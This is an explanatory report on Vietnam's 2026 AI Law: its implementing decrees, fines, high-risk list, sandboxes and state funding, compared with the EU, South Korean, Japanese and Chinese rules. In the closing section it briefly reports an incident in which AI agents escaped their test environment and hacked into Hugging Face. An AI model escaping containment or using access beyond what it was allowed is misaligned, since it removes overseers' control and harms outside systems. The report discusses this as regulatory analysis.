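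The law provides for administrative penalties, criminal prosecution and compensation, but leaves the details of administrative penalties to the Government. In November 2026 the Government announced Decree 401, on violations in the digital technology industry. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists maximum fines of VND 100 million for individuals and VND 200 million (about $7,600) for organisations. The decree takes effect on 22 December, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) and Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).

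Decree 401 mainly enforces the DTI Law. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu'à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) gives the decree's starting date as 22 November and has a fuller list of offences. They include using digital products for prohibited acts and committing fraud to obtain incentives for large AI data centres. The list does not include failing to classify an AI system, notify MOST, label a deepfake or report an incident, and there is no sign yet of a separate decree that sets fines for these failures.

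Other penalties already cover part of what AI companies do. Decree 330 of 19 August 2026, which the Minister of Public Security proposed, not MOST, sets penalties for breaches of cybersecurity and personal-data rules. It also applies to some companies abroad that process Vietnamese citizens' data, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. A May draft on the same subject included stricter measures against AI-made fake news and deepfakes, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). In November the Government issued Decree 415 on science and technology violations. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) links this decree to breaches of the rules for supervised trials.

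For now, a provider that ignores the duties in the AI Law itself has more reason to fear suspension than a fine. Suspension could cost a bank that depends on its lending software far more than VND 200 million.

Conformity assessments have to follow national technical standards, where they exist, as well as the law's general requirements, so the standards affect how strict an assessment will be. In June 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins listed guidance on assessment methods among the things still missing. The law also requires the science minister to issue a national ethics framework based on safety, human rights, well-being and responsible innovation. The framework is to guide later technical standards. Companies do not have to adopt it, but state agencies using AI have a duty to comply with it.

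### What lawyers found late or unclear

Companies had to prepare for the law before its detailed rules were final. The Government released its draft decree for comment on 9 February 2026, less than three weeks before the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. Both the decree and the high-risk list were still drafts when the software trade group BSA (2026) sent its comments on 12 February. The final decree came two months after the law took effect, and the list took effect three and a half months after the decree.

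Tilleke & Gibbins complained in June that the list, the assessment guidance and the portal were still pending. Decree 142 included provisions for the period before the portal opened, but the Government had announced no other formal way to submit a notice. The list and the portal are now available, which resolves those two complaints for new systems.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam and, if the system requires outside certification, a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins also complained that Decree 142 did not clarify how far this second requirement extends, which left its application to cross-border services uncertain. For example, a company in Singapore that offers lending software online to a Vietnamese bank might not know whether it has "provided" the system in Vietnam. Decision 33 shows which systems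 need outside certification, but it does not settle how the requirement applies to cross-border services, and there is no public record of MOST doing so.

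## Where does the law follow the EU AI Act, and where does it differ?

The AI Law takes its definition of an AI system, its main roles and its approach to high-risk systems largely from the EU's risk-based AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It bans fewer uses than the EU Act and places no specific duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It also promises Vietnamese AI companies computing power, money and supervised trials, most of which the EU handles outside its AI Act.

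### The two laws point by point

Both laws define an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the EU Act, such a system "may" adapt after deployment, but in VGP's translation of the Vietnamese law, it must be able to adapt. Read literally, that would exclude software that stops learning once it is released. MOST is unlikely to read it that way, because many of the chatbots and scoring tools that the law is meant to cover don't learn after release.

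The EU Act bans some practices outright, regulates high-risk systems heavily, and requires transparency for chatbots and deepfakes. Vietnam's medium-risk level roughly matches the EU's transparency rules but requires more paperwork. A company whose customer-service chatbot counts as medium-risk must prepare a dossier and notify MOST before launch, while the EU Act requires no such notice.

On bans the EU is much stricter. Both laws prohibit harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The EU Act also bans:

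- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

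An amendment of July 2026 added AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the EU AI Act's list of banned practices. Vietnam's law does not specifically ban any of these, though other laws may cover some of them.

The high-risk lists also have different priorities. The EU's list covers uses in eight areas, including hiring, policing, migration, education and access to essential services, and a separate provision covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Vietnam's list has 46 narrower entries. Two thirds concern transport, and none covers hiring, policing or migration. Vietnam's prime minister can change the list by decision. The European Commission can amend the EU's list of uses, but only under criteria in the Act, and the European Parliament or the member states can block the change.

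In the earlier mortgage example, software that only advises the loan officer making the decision probably falls outside Vietnam's list. The EU Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk even if an officer has the final say. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant in the EU will also be able to ask the bank to explain the software's role in the decision.

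Both laws require a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and both let many providers do it themselves. In the EU, outside bodies mainly assess AI in products that already need outside checks, plus some biometric systems. In Vietnam, the prime minister's list determines which systems need an outside assessment. In May 2026 the law firm VCI Legal wrote that it was unclear which organisations in Vietnam were licensed to carry out assessments. Vietnam does not automatically accept European certificates, since its law only encourages international cooperation on recognising assessment results.

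The largest gap in Vietnam's safeguards is in the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, companies that release such models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk. Its maker must then also evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

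Vietnam applies its risk levels only to systems, so the duties that come with them fall on companies that build products with a model, not on the model's maker. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* warns start-ups that connecting a product to an outside model, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, can change the product's risk level and require them to reclassify it. The EU Act entitles such companies to documentation from the model's maker, but the Vietnamese law does not.

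Vietnam has not yet set fines for breaching the AI Law's main duties. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other violations. Some commentary still quotes a maximum of €30 million or 6 percent, which comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

Vietnam's deadlines are earlier, however. The July 2026 amendment postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In Vietnam, systems already running when the law took effect must comply by March 2027, or by September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The EU also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before its deadlines, unless their makers significantly change the design. A private bank's lending software from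 2025 could therefore run unchanged in Europe for years after it had to comply in Vietnam.

### State support for AI

Vietnam put industrial policy into the same statute as its AI safeguards, while the EU funds AI supercomputers and research through separate programmes. The support for companies in the EU's AI Act is mainly sandboxes, guidance and some relief for small firms. Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) reports that Vietnam's strategy aims for about $5 billion in exports of AI products and services by 2030, and an AI economy worth about 6 percent of GDP.

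Article 16 commits the state to building computing capacity, shared data, testing platforms and general-purpose models, and to offering them as a public service. The models include ones for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Businesses can register to use the shared models. According to VCI Legal, businesses that share data can receive more bandwidth and computing capacity.

The same article lets the prime minister list important AI applications in essential sectors, which must then run on national AI infrastructure so that the state can ensure their safety and security. The EU Act has no similar requirement. National infrastructure includes infrastructure built by companies and social organisations as well as the state, so a hospital system on the list might be able to use a Vietnamese company's data centre. Whether it could use a foreign cloud service would depend on the detailed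 rules.

The Government divided some of this work between two ministries in March 2026. The national AI database will be housed in the National Data Center, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) in *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (2026). MOST handles standards for AI data and models, while the Ministry of Public Security builds the centre's infrastructure and secures the data. A company that relies on the shared data will therefore depend on the police ministry as well as on MOST.

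Article 22 of Vietnam's law provides for a National AI Development Fund, a non-profit state fund outside the regular budget that can accept the risk of failed projects. VietNamNet reported that at the end of 2025, Trần Văn Sơn of NIDiT, a MOST institute, was still presenting AI development funds as one of the law's incentives. In April 2026, MOST was drafting a decree that would have given the fund VND 30 trillion (over $1.1 billion) from the state budget, starting with VND 1 trillion. Hạ Chi's *Vietnam plans $1.2 bln National AI Development Fund* (2026) adds that MOST would have managed the fund and that grants could have covered up to 70 percent of a project's cost.

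Two months later, the ministry proposed not creating the AI fund described in Article 22. On 17 June, Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng agreed that MOST should consult the Government again on that basis and study how to use existing funds instead, according to Vân Trường's *Do not establish new artificial intelligence funds, take advantage of existing funds* (2026). That would avoid duplication, but Article 22 would still describe a fund that doesn't exist.

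The National Technology Innovation Foundation (NATIF), an existing fund under MOST, plans to pay up to half the cost of projects that apply AI in businesses, with a limit of VND 3 billion each (about $114,000). Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam offers up to $150,000 to accelerate enterprise AI adoption* (2026), which gives a higher figure in its headline, says NATIF wants to fund about 15 projects in 2026 and around 50 a year from 2027. The foundation will pay 20 percent of the grant once a company has defined its problem and prepared its data, 30 percent when the model works, and the rest when the system is in use and has measurable benefits.

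By late September, a business association had collected 26 proposals, 14 from companies that wanted to use AI and 12 from companies that wanted to supply it. Fifteen grants of the maximum amount would cost VND 45 billion, less than 5% of the first instalment planned for the AI fund. The grants are based on Vietnam's science and innovation laws, so NATIF could have offered them without the AI Law.

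Under Article 25, start-ups, small and medium-sized companies and research groups with feasible projects can receive vouchers for computing, data, language models, testing platforms and technical advice. The article also provides for help with the cost of conformity assessments for smaller companies, and for free model dossiers and self-assessment tools. These are close to the templates FPT Software asked for during the consultation. The law leaves the approval procedure to the Government and sets no separate budget for the vouchers. Hùng had said in 2025 that the ministry's innovation fund would pay for AI vouchers, but the NATIF grants are a different scheme.

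A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which some legal duties may be relaxed within set limits. Decree 142 created three levels of sandbox for AI, and participation is voluntary. An applicant needs an innovative system, a plan stating the trial's purpose, scope and length, and measures to protect the people affected. If the system threatens life or health, or could cause large-scale property damage, the applicant also needs insurance or a similar guarantee.

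According to Viet An Law, Provincial People's Committees approve trials at the first two levels when they stay within one province, and ministries approve those that cross provincial borders or involve their own units. The Ministry of Public Security approves third-level trials, which involve sensitive personal data, state secrets or systems connected to infrastructure critical to national security. A start-up testing a diagnostic tool on patients' records would probably need that ministry's approval, because health data is sensitive.

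A successful applicant gets a certificate that sets the limits of the trial and lists any duties that the authorities have reduced or waived. Trần Anh Tú, a deputy head of MOST's AI department, stressed in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) that the certificate is not a licence to launch the system afterwards. But the trial results can support a later conformity assessment or a reduction in the company's duties.

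Tú also said that the rules allow relief from civil, criminal and administrative liability, subject to the science and innovation law. The EU Act offers less protection. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from administrative fines but remain liable for damage to others. In early October 2026, five months after Decree 142 took effect, it was unclear whether anyone had entered Vietnam's AI sandbox. Some companies may have to choose between the AI sandbox and a general digital-technology sandbox that the Government set up under the DTI Law.

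### Is the law really a mix of Europe, South Korea and Japan?

VNA's report on the vote said the law combines safeguards modelled on those of the EU and South Korea with support for development similar to Japan's. The table compares the four laws.

| | Vietnam | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on AI uses | Several harmful purposes | More, including biometric uses | None | None |
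| Check before a high-risk system launches | Mandatory assessment | Mandatory assessment, from December 2027 | No general mandatory certification | None |
| Duties for the most powerful models | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine | Not yet set for main duties | €35 million or 7% of turnover | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) | None |
| Support in the same law | Computing, fund, vouchers, sandbox | Sandboxes, help for small firms | Data centres, training data, help for small firms | Research, shared computing and data |

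The law's mandatory conformity assessment follows the EU AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, instead requires companies to manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and loan screening. Unlike the EU and South Korea, Vietnam did not adopt safety rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

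Vietnam's law is closer to South Korea's than to Japan's. Both Vietnam and South Korea put industrial support and safety duties in one law and gave their science ministries a leading role. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and it asks companies to cooperate with government policy but does not fine those that refuse. It supports shared computing facilities and datasets, much as Article 16 of Vietnam's law does. The Vietnam News Agency cites incentives, a sandbox, a development fund and vouchers as examples of Japanese-style support, but Japan's Act does not create an AI sandbox, AI fund or voucher scheme.

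The drafters could learn little from how the foreign laws they used as models worked in practice. When the Assembly voted in December 2025, South Korea's law had not taken effect and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems had not begun to apply.

The official description omits China, which also regulates AI-generated content. China has no comprehensive AI law, but its labelling rules of September 2025 are broader than Vietnam's. They require visible labels on AI-generated text as well as on images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Online platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. Vietnam's AI Law puts labelling duties on providers and deployers, not on platforms as such.

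China also controls what chatbots produce. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Vietnam's AI Law sets no political requirements for chatbots' answers, and MOST does not approve chatbots before launch. But Article 7 bans using AI for anything that other laws prohibit, and Vietnam's Penal Code makes it a crime to produce or spread material against the state. Vietnamese authorities can therefore punish some of the same content without an AI-specific rule.

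### Security, "falsified content" and biometrics

Vietnam's AI Law contains provisions similar to those that rights groups have opposed in other laws. In 2018, Human Rights Watch urged Vietnam to withdraw a cybersecurity bill that the group considered too vague. In Europe, Access Now, Amnesty International and European Digital Rights opposed the EU AI Act's national-security exemption and campaigned for a full ban on facial recognition in public spaces.

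Vietnam's law exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cipher work. The EU and South Korea also exempt AI for defence and national security, but the EU Act does cover ordinary policing. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security runs both the police and the security services, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a system is solely for security.

Article 7 also bans using AI to create or spread "falsified content" that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. The Government justifies controls on fake content by pointing to the real harm that deepfakes do. But the law doesn't define falsified content, and this ban is easier to break than the one on deception because the content only has to be capable of causing serious harm. An activist who posts an AI-generated video of a protest could fall under the ban if officials decide that it might cause disorder.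 Labelling the video as AI-generated would help the activist's case, but the law doesn't make labelling a defence.

The missing biometric bans matter most for policing. The AI Law does not specifically forbid police from matching faces from street cameras against a watch list, and the high-risk list covers large-scale biometric identification only in public-interest civil cases. The Government can point to data-protection law and to the AI Law's general principles on privacy and human rights. It can also add systems to the high-risk list quickly, which was Hùng's argument for keeping the list out of the statute. These safeguards still leave the limits on police use largely to the Government, whereas the EU put its limits in the Act itself.

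### The ministry's position abroad

Vietnam presents its law as a contribution to AI governance in Southeast Asia. ASEAN, the regional bloc, has preferred voluntary rules on digital policy for ten years, which suits Vietnam. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the bloc's digital ministers endorsed in 2024, is not binding.

ASEAN's 2016 framework on personal data was not binding either.

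In August 2026 Vietnam hosted the ASEAN Law Forum in Hanoi, which dealt with AI in the legal system rather than a regional version of Vietnam's law. Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Lê Tiến Châu proposed common principles for using AI in lawmaking and law enforcement, building on the ASEAN guide. He wanted ASEAN to lead this work by consensus while respecting each member's sovereignty. At the close, Deputy Justice Minister Nguyễn Thanh Tịnh said members agreed on the rule of law, transparency and accountability as the basis for AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam calls for AI development grounded in rule of law, transparency* (2026).

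In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models to give companies time to make them safe, and OpenAI announced more independent evaluation. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed working with partners such as Canada and the United Kingdom on model evaluation and early warning. Reporters asked MOST for its view, and NIDiT gave it in writing on 30 September.

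The reply, in Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026), did not endorse a slowdown. NIDiT accepted that advanced AI brings significant new risks, but argued that one incident could not show that AI in general had escaped human control. In that incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its AI agents escaped their controlled environment during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. NIDiT described Vietnam's approach as similar to the Commission's, and cited the AI Law and the national AI ethics framework, both in effect since March. It also wrote that "legal liability does not shift to the machine," however autonomous a system becomes.

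The law supports that last point. If a developer in Vietnam had a similar escape, it would still have to fix or suspend the system and notify the authorities, whatever the software had done on its own.

The law gives much less support to the comparison with the Commission. Liability and incident reports mostly matter after something has gone wrong, while the September proposals were about testing powerful models beforehand. The EU Act requires such testing for models with systemic risk, but Vietnam's law does not. A foreign company that offers a powerful chatbot in Vietnam may have to notify MOST, disclose that the chatbot is AI and report incidents, but it does not have to show that anyone has tested whether the underlying model can hack other systems.

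Vietnam has a reasonable case for leaving safety tests of the most powerful models to others. The companies that build them are mainly American and Chinese, and Vietnam has little leverage over how they train their models. It can also benefit from tests the EU requires if the companies release the same models in both places. But Article 16 commits the Vietnamese state to building its own general-purpose models, and the law sets no specific safety tests for those either.
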